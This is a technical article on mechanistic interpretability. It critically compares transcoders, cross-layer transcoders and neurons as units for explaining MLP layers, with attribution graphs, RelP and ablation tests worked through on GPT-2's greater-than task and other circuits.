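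*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with an SAE on a model whose MLP layers are sparse by design, so that each output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest match was also 52.6 per cent higher for the transcoder. This is good evidence that training on both input and output helps to recover the parts of a sparse computation. It may be a favourable test, though, because a transcoder has the same form as the layer it had to recover. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, hundreds of neurons can contribute on a single token.

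### The greater-than task again

Dunefsky and colleagues then applied the method to MLP 10 in the greater-than circuit, where analyzing neurons had not explained the input side. They traced the transcoder's features back to the start year through head 9.1, one of the heads that copy it to the last position, to find which start years would activate each feature. They used direct logit attribution of the decoder vector to find which end years each feature promotes. Features that mattered for the task responded to a range of start years and promoted the years that follow.

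A feature of this kind is easy to describe but doesn't set an exact boundary. Suppose feature P is active for start years 35 to 44 and raises the years from 45 upwards, while feature Q is active for 40 to 49 and raises those from 50 upwards. For start year 42, both are active, so 45 to 49 get one boost and later years get two. For 47, only Q is active, so only years from 50 upwards get a boost. Neither feature separates 43 from 41 when the start year is 42. The sharp rise in the model's probabilities just after the start year must come from other features with narrower or shifted ranges, or from other layers.

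The transcoder study confirms the overall mechanism that Hanna and colleagues had already found with neurons, in which MLP 10 adds up fixed patterns over the end years. Its addition is mainly that single units become readable. Unlike some of the most important neurons, a transcoder feature that responds to a band of years and promotes later ones is a recognisable piece of the task. The encoder vector also predicts how the feature will respond to start years that the researcher hasn't tried, whereas a neuron's plot only records what happened on the prompts tested. (Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how many features and how many neurons MLP 10 needs for the task, which is a separate question from how readable they are.)

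Path patching had shown that MLP 10 depends mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. Head 9.1 can affect MLP 10 directly or through MLP 9, and a de-embedding through the head covers only the direct route. That route is the easiest to interpret, but it may not be the most important. Patching the two routes separately into the same features would help compare their effects.

The study also doesn't settle whether the layer compares numbers or uses memorised sets of later years. As with the neuron plots, a response to neighbouring start years would fit either explanation.

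### Same output, different computation

A transcoder learns only from the layer's inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder may predict the output accurately without using the layer's mechanism, in which case its explanation may fail on unfamiliar data.

Suppose, for example, that an MLP layer receives two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, that are always equal in the training text, and returns *x*<sub>1</sub>. A transcoder that returns *x*<sub>2</sub> has no reconstruction error, but its encoder vector picks out the wrong number. The mistake shows up only if someone changes *x*<sub>1</sub> but not *x*<sub>2</sub>. Similarly, each start year's token and its position on the curve always occur together, so a transcoder could use either one, regardless of which one the MLP layer uses.

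We can look for such differences by comparing slopes as well as outputs. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. In the toy case, the Jacobian is (1, 0) for the layer and (0, 1) for the transcoder, so their cosine similarity is 0 even though their outputs agree. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of *d<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> over its active features, so we can check each feature's contribution separately.

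Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians for Gemma 3 4B and found it was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that each closely resemble a single neuron, with encoder and decoder vectors pointing in almost the same directions as the neuron's input and output vectors. These features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05.

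They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those resembled single neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match. A feature that appears in only one of two training runs is a poor candidate for a unit of the model's own computation.

Some of this instability probably comes from the training procedure. With one of the two procedures that Shabalin and Piotrowski used, features unlike any neuron stayed close to their random starting directions. With the other, most active features moved a long way, and a substantial number of features unlike any neuron recurred between runs. Such features may also be useful. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each had several meanings were active in one layer. The transcoder's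 features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner unit for the colour.

Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers have a simpler design than those in their models. The check would take little compute for the greater-than features in MLP 10, as it only needs the cosine similarity between each feature's two vectors and those of the 3,072 neurons. If the features were single neurons with a higher activation threshold, the transcoder would mostly provide a tidier version of the neuron account. Features that combined several neurons and recurred across training runs would be evidence of structure that the neuron plots missed.

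One proposed change to training, Jacobian matching, penalises differences between the transcoder's slopes and the original layer's, which would rule out the wrong solution in the toy case. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried another change, starting each encoder vector at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. At a width of about 256,000 features, this raised the share of features whose encoder at least loosely resembled a neuron from 11 to 92 per cent, and training reached the same loss faster. The features are then easier to relate to the model's neurons, though this doesn't prove that they compute the same thing.

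Low reconstruction error is thus not enough, but high error is still a problem because the part of the MLP layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce also flows into later layers, and no feature accounts for it. If this part carries the boundary between valid and invalid years, a graph of features can look complete and still leave out the most interesting step. One way to check is to replace the layer's output with the transcoder's and measure the probability difference and the cutoff sharpness.

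### Large weights that do nothing

The fixed half of the attribution also has a weakness, because the dot product *d<sub>i</sub>* · *e<sub>j</sub>* is defined for every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together. GPT-2 small fits all its features into 768 dimensions, so many unrelated vectors will overlap by accident.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures how common this is in a one-layer transformer with a transcoder in place of its MLP layer. The researchers calculated the fixed weights between all tokens, positions, features and output tokens, then estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions on real text. The token "IN" has its largest direct weight to the continuation "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Among the weights from "IN", the median was about a third the size of the largest, but the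 median effect was 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect. Across the whole model, removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01.

In one of their de-embedding examples, a feature is strongly active only on line breaks, but the direct weight from the line-break token doesn't stand out from many weak positive ones. Describing this feature by its highest-scoring tokens would be wrong. For another feature, which responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were exactly the useful ones. Fixed weights are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a researcher has to check those hypotheses against activations on real prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes two later tools that divide the work in this way. WeightLens infers a feature's meaning from the weights alone, and CircuitLens examines which inputs activated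 a feature and how it then affected the output.

The greater-than study is less prone to this problem than most. Its prompts contain the year tokens that the de-embeddings score, and head 9.1 attends to them, so the predicted responses are easy to compare with measured ones.

### Why a head attends where it does

The attribution formula for attention heads fixes the attention weight *A<sub>ts</sub>* at its value on the prompt, so it shows what head 9.1 passes on from the start year but not why the head attends there. This gap is tolerable for greater-than, where a single number in the prompt matters, but on other prompts it hides the main step. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about visiting Aunt Sally with "Sally", a transcoder graph shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but not why the model copies that word rather than another.

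Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting the attention score into features. Before scores are turned into weights, a head's score for attending from position *t* to position *s* is *x<sub>t</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*W<sub>QK</sub>x<sub>s</sub>*, where *W<sub>QK</sub>* is another fixed matrix. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and each pair contributes the product of its two activations and a fixed number. For the Aunt Sally prompt, an important feature at the earlier "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed it from the scores of the relevant heads, the model predicted other names typical of aunts.

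The improvement required a tradeoff. Transcoder features in distant layers can affect each other through a great many chains of attention heads, so Kamath and colleagues switched to SAEs on the residual stream in every layer. Each link then crosses only one attention layer, though several heads in that layer can share it. But links through MLP layers again depend on the input, the problem transcoders were meant to solve. An alternative was to keep the transcoders and add SAEs on the attention outputs, but errors then accumulated from layer to layer. The method also explains attention scores only one position at a time. The final attention weights depend on how the scores at all positions compare, which researchers still have to investigate by hand.

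### More cases, and what an intervention tests

Dunefsky and colleagues had few case studies: greater-than and some blind studies, in which they tried to explain a feature without seeing the text that activates it. Newer work has widened the range. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) both use per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features, the latter on the Qwen-3 models, and both change features to test what they do. To switch a feature off, they set its activation to zero and call the resulting list of activations *z*′. They then add the difference to the real MLP layer's output:

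$$\text{MLP}(x) + W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

If a feature in MLP 10 had an activation of 4.0, the intervention would subtract 4.0 times the feature's decoder vector from the layer's output and leave the rest unchanged. This keeps everything the transcoder failed to reproduce, so reconstruction error can't cause a change in the model's answer.

This is a sound test of whether a decoder vector affects the answer in the way its label implies, but a weaker test of the encoder. The transcoder determines how much to subtract, and the subtraction would have the same effect if the real layer had produced that part of its output from something else in the input. To test the encoder, a researcher has to change the real layer's input along *e<sub>i</sub>* and check whether its output moves along *d<sub>i</sub>*.

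## Replacing every layer with a cross-layer transcoder

In the greater-than circuit, MLPs 8 to 11 all help raise the probability of the later years, and each feeds the layers after it. With a separate transcoder for every layer, this can show up as a long chain of nearly identical features, because models often strengthen the same signal in one layer after another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) shortens these chains by letting one feature write to many layers.

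A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature. But it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. If *z*<sup>(*k*)</sup> holds the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, the reconstruction of layer *l*'s output is

$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, z^{(k)}$$

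In GPT-2 small, a feature in layer 0 has 12 decoder vectors and a feature in layer 11 has one. Training adjusts all layers' features together to minimise the total reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder merged all of these into features in layer 1.

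### Full and local replacement models

A full replacement model uses the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP layer's output and leaves the attention layers working as usual. Errors build up because each layer receives input that earlier reconstructions have distorted. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer test model had ten million features, and the replacement model's top token matched the original model's in about half of cases. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

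A local replacement model is specific to one prompt. It adds back the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and it fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. Its output on that prompt is then identical to the original model's. This would be true even if the CLT had no features, because the corrections would supply the full MLP outputs, so the match is not evidence that the features are good. The match also doesn't extend to other prompts.

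### Building and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect each other on its prompt. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the likely output tokens and the corrections, called error nodes. An edge between two features is again an activation times a fixed weight, but the weight now adds up all the decoder vectors that the source feature writes before the target reads. At a single token position, leaving out routes through attention heads, the edge from feature *s* in layer *l<sub>s</sub>* to feature *t* in layer *l<sub>t</sub>* is

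$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{l = l_s}^{l_t - 1} d_s^{(l)} \cdot e_t$$

Suppose *s* reads at layer 6 with an activation of 4.0, *t* reads at layer 9, and the dot products for layers 6, 7 and 8 are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The edge weight from *s* to *t* is 4.0 × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 1.4.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so every trace that reaches it ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

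Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph as follows:

1. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix *N*.
2. They add up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes, *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + …, which equals (*I* − *N*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*.
3. They score each node by its total influence on the output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.
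4. They keep the top nodes that together hold about 80 per cent of the influence, and then the top edges that hold about 98 per cent of what remains.

For example, if an output token receives 3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If half of P's input comes from an error node, that node's influence through P is 0.375. Q's share is positive even though its contribution to the token is negative, so a high influence score doesn't mean that a feature supports the answer.

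The threshold matters a great deal for readability. On one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95 per cent of the influence left 236 nodes and keeping 80 per cent left 55. (Other researchers choose slightly different settings. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which builds such graphs for a version of GPT-2 with sparse attention, keeps 95 per cent of the edge effects.)

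Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph relies on error nodes with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from errors. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The CLT did clearly better, but about two-fifths of the influence still came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

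### Goodfire's test on greater-than

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on GPT-2 small. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, trained a CLT on 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all, and an average of 79 are active at a time. Counting every decoder vector, it has about 3.4 billion weights, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. The token accuracy is 59 per cent, which presumably means that the full replacement model's top token matches GPT-2's that often. Goodfire doesn't report how well the replacement model performs the greater-than task.

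Goodfire built one attribution graph, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It took the 16 features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely output tokens, for a total of 160 before removing duplicates. It then ran about 100 prompts, one for each start year, and recorded the features' activations at the last token. To find which end years a feature promotes, it summed the feature's decoder vectors and applied direct logit attribution to the sum. It describes nine features that it chose by hand because they were especially clear or interesting.

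| Feature | Start years that activate it | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly any | raises years above 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 407684 | nearly any | raises years above about 15, lowers earlier ones |
| 451291 | many, with gaps | mostly raises years above 39 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | raises years from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | raises years around 11 |
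| 402486 | below 27 | raises early years, lowers later ones |
| 399423 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 456115 | not specified | raises multiples of 5, lowers their neighbours |
| 475549 | mainly some years ending in 1 | raises years ending in 2 |

Feature 425104 has the largest edge to the answer "18", yet it would also raise the answer "62" when the start year is 90. Goodfire found this lack of dependence on the start year puzzling. Part of the explanation is that a feature, like a neuron, can only scale a fixed pattern over the end years, so a feature that is about equally active on every prompt favours the same end years every time.

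Goodfire also says feature 402486 seems incorrect for the task because it favours small years. But for the start year 1711, most of the years it raises are valid, and it could help produce the soft upper limit in GPT-2's answers by lowering later years.

### How the features compare with earlier accounts

One of the most important neurons in MLP 10 promotes later years regardless of the start year, much like feature 425104. Feature 461858 is the closest match to the single-layer transcoder's features, responding to a band of start years and promoting the years that follow. It doesn't set an exact boundary either, since for start year 14 it also promotes the incorrect years 11 to 14.

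The features for even years, for multiples of 5 and for years ending in 2 have no clear counterpart in the neuron account. They resemble the partial rules researchers have found in arithmetic, and they may explain some of the fine variation in GPT-2's probabilities. The features don't help GPT-2 tell later years from earlier ones.

Feature 349410 responds to a single start year, which looks like an entry in a lookup table. This doesn't settle whether GPT-2 compares numbers or memorises sets of later years, because the narrowness could come from the CLT. CLT training rewards features that are rarely active, and 49,152 features per layer are more than enough for one per year. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger CLTs had more specific features.

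### Did the method recover the known mechanism?

Goodfire concludes that its results replicate and validate the ability of CLTs to find interesting structure with little manual work. This conclusion is fair about where the computation happens. In the graph, many features lead from the start year to the last position and become more concentrated in the later layers, which agrees with path patching. The evidence that the CLT recovered the mechanism is much weaker.

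One reason is that the prompt uses a start year of 11, so only ten of the years from 02 to 99 are wrong, and a feature that always favours large years looks useful. A start year such as 60 would have been a harder test. Features also rank highly for raising likely answers, whether or not they lower the wrong ones. Goodfire acknowledges that combining scores from several prompts might remove some irrelevant features.

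Goodfire chose nine features by hand, which shows that readable features exist, but not how common they are or how much of the behaviour they produce. It presents these features one at a time. The natural comparison with the neuron study, which sums over its top ten neurons, would be a sum over all the selected features for every start year.

The features' labels are uncertain too. In ordinary text, 425104 is most active just before the larger years in a series of dates, including one in Roman numerals, which suggests that it is sensitive to the earlier dates. But its effect on the task prompts hardly depends on the start year. Feature 349410 responds only to 11 on the task, but in ordinary text it is active before many different numbers under 30. The even-year feature is most active in ordinary text on words like the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire takes this as a sign of a general concept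 of opposites, but the feature could equally have two unrelated meanings.

Goodfire suggests that the mismatch arises because direct logit attribution treats each feature in isolation. Text examples can also mislead on their own. GPT-2's input doesn't include the number that comes next, so a feature that is active before large numbers may be responding to something else that tends to precede them. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake with addition. Based on the text that followed, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's activation on every two-digit addition problem. The year-by-year grid is likewise the better guide to what a feature does on the greater-than task.

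Goodfire reports no ablation or steering test. Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", for instance, they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph's separate paths for size and final digit. Such tests have to check more than direct edges, because changing a feature almost automatically changes whatever its decoder vectors feed into. On the greater-than task, one could suppress the selected features in prompts with start years other than 11 and measure the probability difference and cutoff sharpness.

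### When a feature skips a layer

Letting each feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to many layers shortens the graph, but it can also hide steps the model takes. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this with a hand-built two-layer network. The network checks whether exactly one of two inputs is true, does the same for a second pair, and then combines the results in its second layer. The CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders kept the step in which the second layer combines the results.

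The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so four vectors of equal norm incur only roughly twice the penalty of one. Adding outputs to an active feature therefore increases the penalty less than activating another feature in a later layer. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in these models. One proposed remedy is to penalise each decoder vector separately, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

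This matters for greater-than because MLP 8 works largely through later MLP layers. Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8, so the feature's decoder vectors can directly supply parts of the outputs of MLPs 9, 10 and 11. The graph would then show one step where GPT-2 may take several. Head 9.1 brings in the start year after MLP 8 has run, so it can't affect this feature. Per-layer transcoders are a useful check, even though their graphs are longer.

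### Why removing one feature often changes nothing

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, study how to choose a small set of CLT features before paying to have a language model describe them. They estimate that descriptions cost about 2.35 cents per feature, or $98 for all the features active on one prompt in Llama 3.2 1B. Their basic method, feature attribution patching (FAP), is much like EAP but scores features instead of connections, adding up each feature's estimated effects at all the places it writes to.

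They compared FAP with patching features one at a time, on indirect object identification and docstring completion. In Llama, about 4,190 features were active per prompt, counting each token position separately, but only about 255 had a measurable effect when patched individually. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 5,190 and 185. One-at-a-time patching ranked the remaining features almost at random. On indirect object identification in Llama, using 800 features instead of 50 reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 1.33 to 0.22 with FAP. With one-at-a-time patching, it fell only from 1.26 to 1.13.

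Chen and colleagues attribute the missing effects to redundancy, where other features with a similar role compensate when one is removed. CLTs often contain groups of such features. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" that responded to different spellings and contexts but fed the same later features. They usually merge such features by hand into a "supernode" and suppress them together, but Goodfire skipped this step. Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, because a feature at a position before the two prompts diverge has the same activation on both, so patching it can't change anything.

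To catch features that matter mainly in combination, Chen and colleagues compare the effect of a pair with the sum of its separate effects. If *R* is how much of the task score a set of features recovers, then

$$\text{synergy}(f, g) = R(\{f, g\}) - R(\{f\}) - R(\{g\})$$

In Llama, a feature for tokens starting with "J" had a synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names, so the two have more effect together than separately. Its synergy with a feature for "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests that they overlap. An extended version of FAP uses positive synergy to include features just below the cutoff. For circuits of 50 features on indirect object identification, this raised faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma, but the gain disappeared at 200 features.

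Even the better circuits explain only part of the behaviour when they are small enough to read. With 100 features, faithfulness was at most 0.35 in Llama and 0.40 in Gemma, and it took 800 to reach 0.76 and 0.90. Both tasks also depend heavily on attention, so these numbers may not apply to greater-than. Still, the redundancy is a reason to ablate Goodfire's features in groups. If removing feature 425104 alone left GPT-2's answers unchanged, feature 407684, which has a very similar effect, could have compensated.

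## Comparing neurons and learned features on equal terms

Learned features are often easier to label than neurons, but they don't necessarily explain an MLP layer better. A transcoder can score higher because it offers more units to choose from, because the rule for ranking units favors it, or because its errors don't count towards the score. Neurons can score lower because researchers measured them in the wrong place. Several studies since 2024 have compared the two, and some of their disagreements come from choices like these.

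### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following test would fairly compare how compactly neurons and transcoder features explain one MLP layer on one task.

1. Take the neurons and the features from the same layer, using the neurons' activations before the output matrix mixes them together. Otherwise a difference between two places in the model can look like a difference between neurons and features.
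2. Select units on one sample of prompts and score them on another. A transcoder has far more features than the layer has neurons, so it has more chances to contain a unit that fits a small sample by accident.
3. Rank both kinds of unit by the same rule, preferably an estimate of each unit's effect on the task score. If the rule works badly for one kind, that kind will seem to need more units than it does.
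4. Keep the top *k* units, put all the others in a comparable off state, and plot the score for many values of *k*. A single value might fall where one curve is briefly ahead.
5. Mark the scores of the complete layer and the complete transcoder on the same plot. The gap between them is what reconstruction error costs on this task. Anyone who adds the error back should also report the score at *k* = 0, because the error alone may carry much of the behaviour.
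6. Report the cost of training, and repeat the test with a transcoder trained from different random weights. The neurons come with the model, while a transcoder for one layer of GPT-2 small has about 38 million weights to train, eight times as many as the layer itself.

### The greater-than test on MLP 10

Dunefsky and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the greater-than task. They used 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each two-digit YY. They then picked the 100 neurons and the 100 transcoder features in MLP 10 whose activations varied most across the prompts. For every *k* from 1 to 100, they kept the top *k* units of one kind, set the rest to zero, and measured the average probability difference.

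With fewer than 24 units, the features did better. A handful of them recovered most of the original model's score, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. However, adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the transcoder's score. Direct logit attribution showed that this feature, number 5315, raises the logits of all years about equally, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might be why the score fell.

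The explanation seems incomplete, because boosting every year equally lowers the probability difference only on prompts where the invalid years are already more likely than the valid ones. Suppose the valid years have a total probability of 0.60, the invalid years 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20, for a difference of 0.40. If a feature doubles the odds of every year relative to the other tokens, the valid years get 0.67 and the invalid ones 0.22, and the difference rises to 0.44. The drop could instead come from a slight trend in the feature's effect from earlier to later years, or from the rescaling at the end of the model. A large vector in the residual stream makes the model divide everything by a larger number, which shrinks the other features' contributions and makes the boundary between valid and invalid years less sharp.

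Dunefsky and colleagues also plot the transcoder's curve without feature 5315. This suggests what a better selection of features could achieve, but comparing it with the neurons' curve is fair only if harmful neurons are dropped by the same rule.

The feature got into the top 24 because the ranking used variance, which measures how much a unit's activation changes, not how much it affects the answer. For example, a neuron whose activation ranges from 0 to 4 can have 16 times the variance of one that ranges from 0 to 1. But if the first raises a valid year's logit by 0.1 per unit of activation and the second by 1.0, the first adds at most 0.4 to the logit and the second adds up to 1.0. In one version of their tests, Ye and colleagues partly correct for this by multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. That still leaves out the vector's direction, so it would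 be better here to rank units by the effect of patching their direct route to the logits, as Hanna and colleagues did for the neurons.

The ranking and scoring also used the same 100 prompts. These include 1799, which has no valid end year, and 1700, which GPT-2's tokenizer usually encodes as a single token. These flaws affect both curves and probably matter less than the ranking.

Even the complete transcoder didn't reach the original model's score, whereas the neurons must reach it once all 3,072 are included. The result is good evidence that a few features approximate MLP 10 better than the same number of high-variance neurons, but an exact account of the layer still needs the neurons.

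### Is zero a fair off state?

Training pushes most transcoder features to exactly zero on most inputs, so zero is a natural value for them. GPT-2's neurons are rarely exactly zero, because their nonlinearity turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, down to about −0.17. Many neurons are also weakly active on every prompt.

If a neuron's activation varies between 0.3 and 0.7 over the 100 prompts, setting it to zero changes the layer's output on all 100. If a feature equals 2 on five prompts and 0 on the other 95, setting it to zero changes the output on only those five. Setting nearly 3,000 neurons to zero together also removes any constant output they normally produce, which could hurt the score even if none of those neurons helps to compare years.

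The two curves also start from different points. With every feature off, the transcoder still outputs its bias, which training can set close to the layer's typical output. The MLP layer outputs only *b*<sub>out</sub> when every neuron is off, and this vector need not be close to the typical output because the model learned it with at least some neurons always active. The transcoder may therefore have an advantage before any features are selected.

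Mean ablation would be fairer to the neurons. Replacing the neuron in the example with its average of 0.5 changes its activation by at most 0.2. But the feature's average is 0.1, a value it never takes on any prompt. Resampling from the 01 prompt gives every unit a value it does take and tests what each unit contributes to this task, so I would choose that method first to repeat the experiment.

### Measuring neurons before the output matrix

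Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) once seemed much better than neurons, partly because of where researchers measured the neurons. In several benchmarks, a "neuron" was one coordinate of the MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues compared these coordinates with the activations inside the layer, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The task has four sentence types. In one, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they scored units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the rest with their means, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

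Circuits made of the inner activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages useful signals to line up with single neurons. Nothing comparable favours the output coordinates. If one neuron carries the subject's grammatical number, its output vector spreads that signal over as many as 4,096 coordinates, and a circuit made of output coordinates has to include a large share of them.

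With integrated gradients as the attribution method for both, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the ranking rule.

### How RelP ranks units

The new rule, relevance patching or RelP, comes from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed it concurrently. It estimates what would happen if a component *u* took its value from the altered prompt:

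$$\text{RelP}(u) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \rho_u$$

As in edge attribution patching, the first factor is the change in the component's output. The second factor replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient *ρ<sub>u</sub>*, which comes from a backward pass through a simplified model. The simplification holds certain quantities at their values on the original prompt:

- In a normalisation step, it holds the number that the model divides by.
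- In an attention head, it holds the attention weights.
- In GPT-2's nonlinearity, which multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1, it holds Φ(*x*).
- Where a model multiplies two signals together, as the gated MLP layers in Llama do, it halves the gradient so that the two signals don't each get credit for the whole product.

GPT-2 small has no gates, so it needs only the first three rules.

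A single neuron shows why this can help. Suppose its input is −0.75 on the original prompt and patching an earlier component would raise it to 0. The neuron's output would then rise from −0.17 to 0. But the slope of the nonlinearity at −0.75 is about 0.001, so an ordinary gradient predicts almost no change. RelP uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 in place of the slope and predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17, which is correct. But if patching raised the input to 2 instead, the output would rise by 2.12, and RelP would predict only 0.62.

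Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from RelP and plain attribution patching with the effects of real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary-and-John task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for plain attribution patching. Plain attribution patching is a weak baseline, though. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues ran ten backward passes for integrated gradients. They also report that RelP outperforms the other attribution methods on the MIB benchmark.

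### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

With RelP, Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness from about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons. They counted a neuron at two token positions as two units. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream. The earlier advantage of SAE features on this task therefore came largely from where activations were measured and how units were ranked.

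Arora and colleagues' way of counting units also slightly favours the SAEs. Following Marks and colleagues, they let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a node, which has no equivalent for neurons. Each such node can contain thousands of values that no feature explains, but it adds only one to the circuit's size.

Two hundred neurons are still a lot to interpret, and the connections between them are harder to interpret. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

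In their second case study, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found the same kinds of group in a different model using a cross-layer transcoder (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations changed the model's top answer in the direction the label implied. On 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

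This is strong evidence that some neurons have a readable role, but the 23 neurons were chosen by hand from 257, and the other 234 may be much less clear. The study also compares neurons with SAEs but not with transcoders, which are more relevant to explaining how a layer works.

### Pruned MLP layers against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski make that comparison on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They keep only the *k* neurons with the largest activations on each token, usually 32 to 128, which turns the MLP layer into a narrow transcoder with the model's own weights. In a gated layer a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so they treat the two signs as separate units. (GPT-2's neurons can't go below −0.17, so splitting them would make little difference.)

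| Measure | Which does better |
|---|---|
| Match with the model's predictions | neurons, after a trained correction |
| Reconstruction of the layer's output | transcoders |
| Match with the layer's slopes, in late layers | neurons |
| Detecting 113 general concepts | neurons |
| Representing specific word pairs | transcoders |
| Clarity of the strongest activations | about equal |
| Clarity over the full range of activations | transcoders |

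The first two rows seem to contradict each other. Shabalin and Piotrowski measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m - \bar{m} \rVert^2}$$

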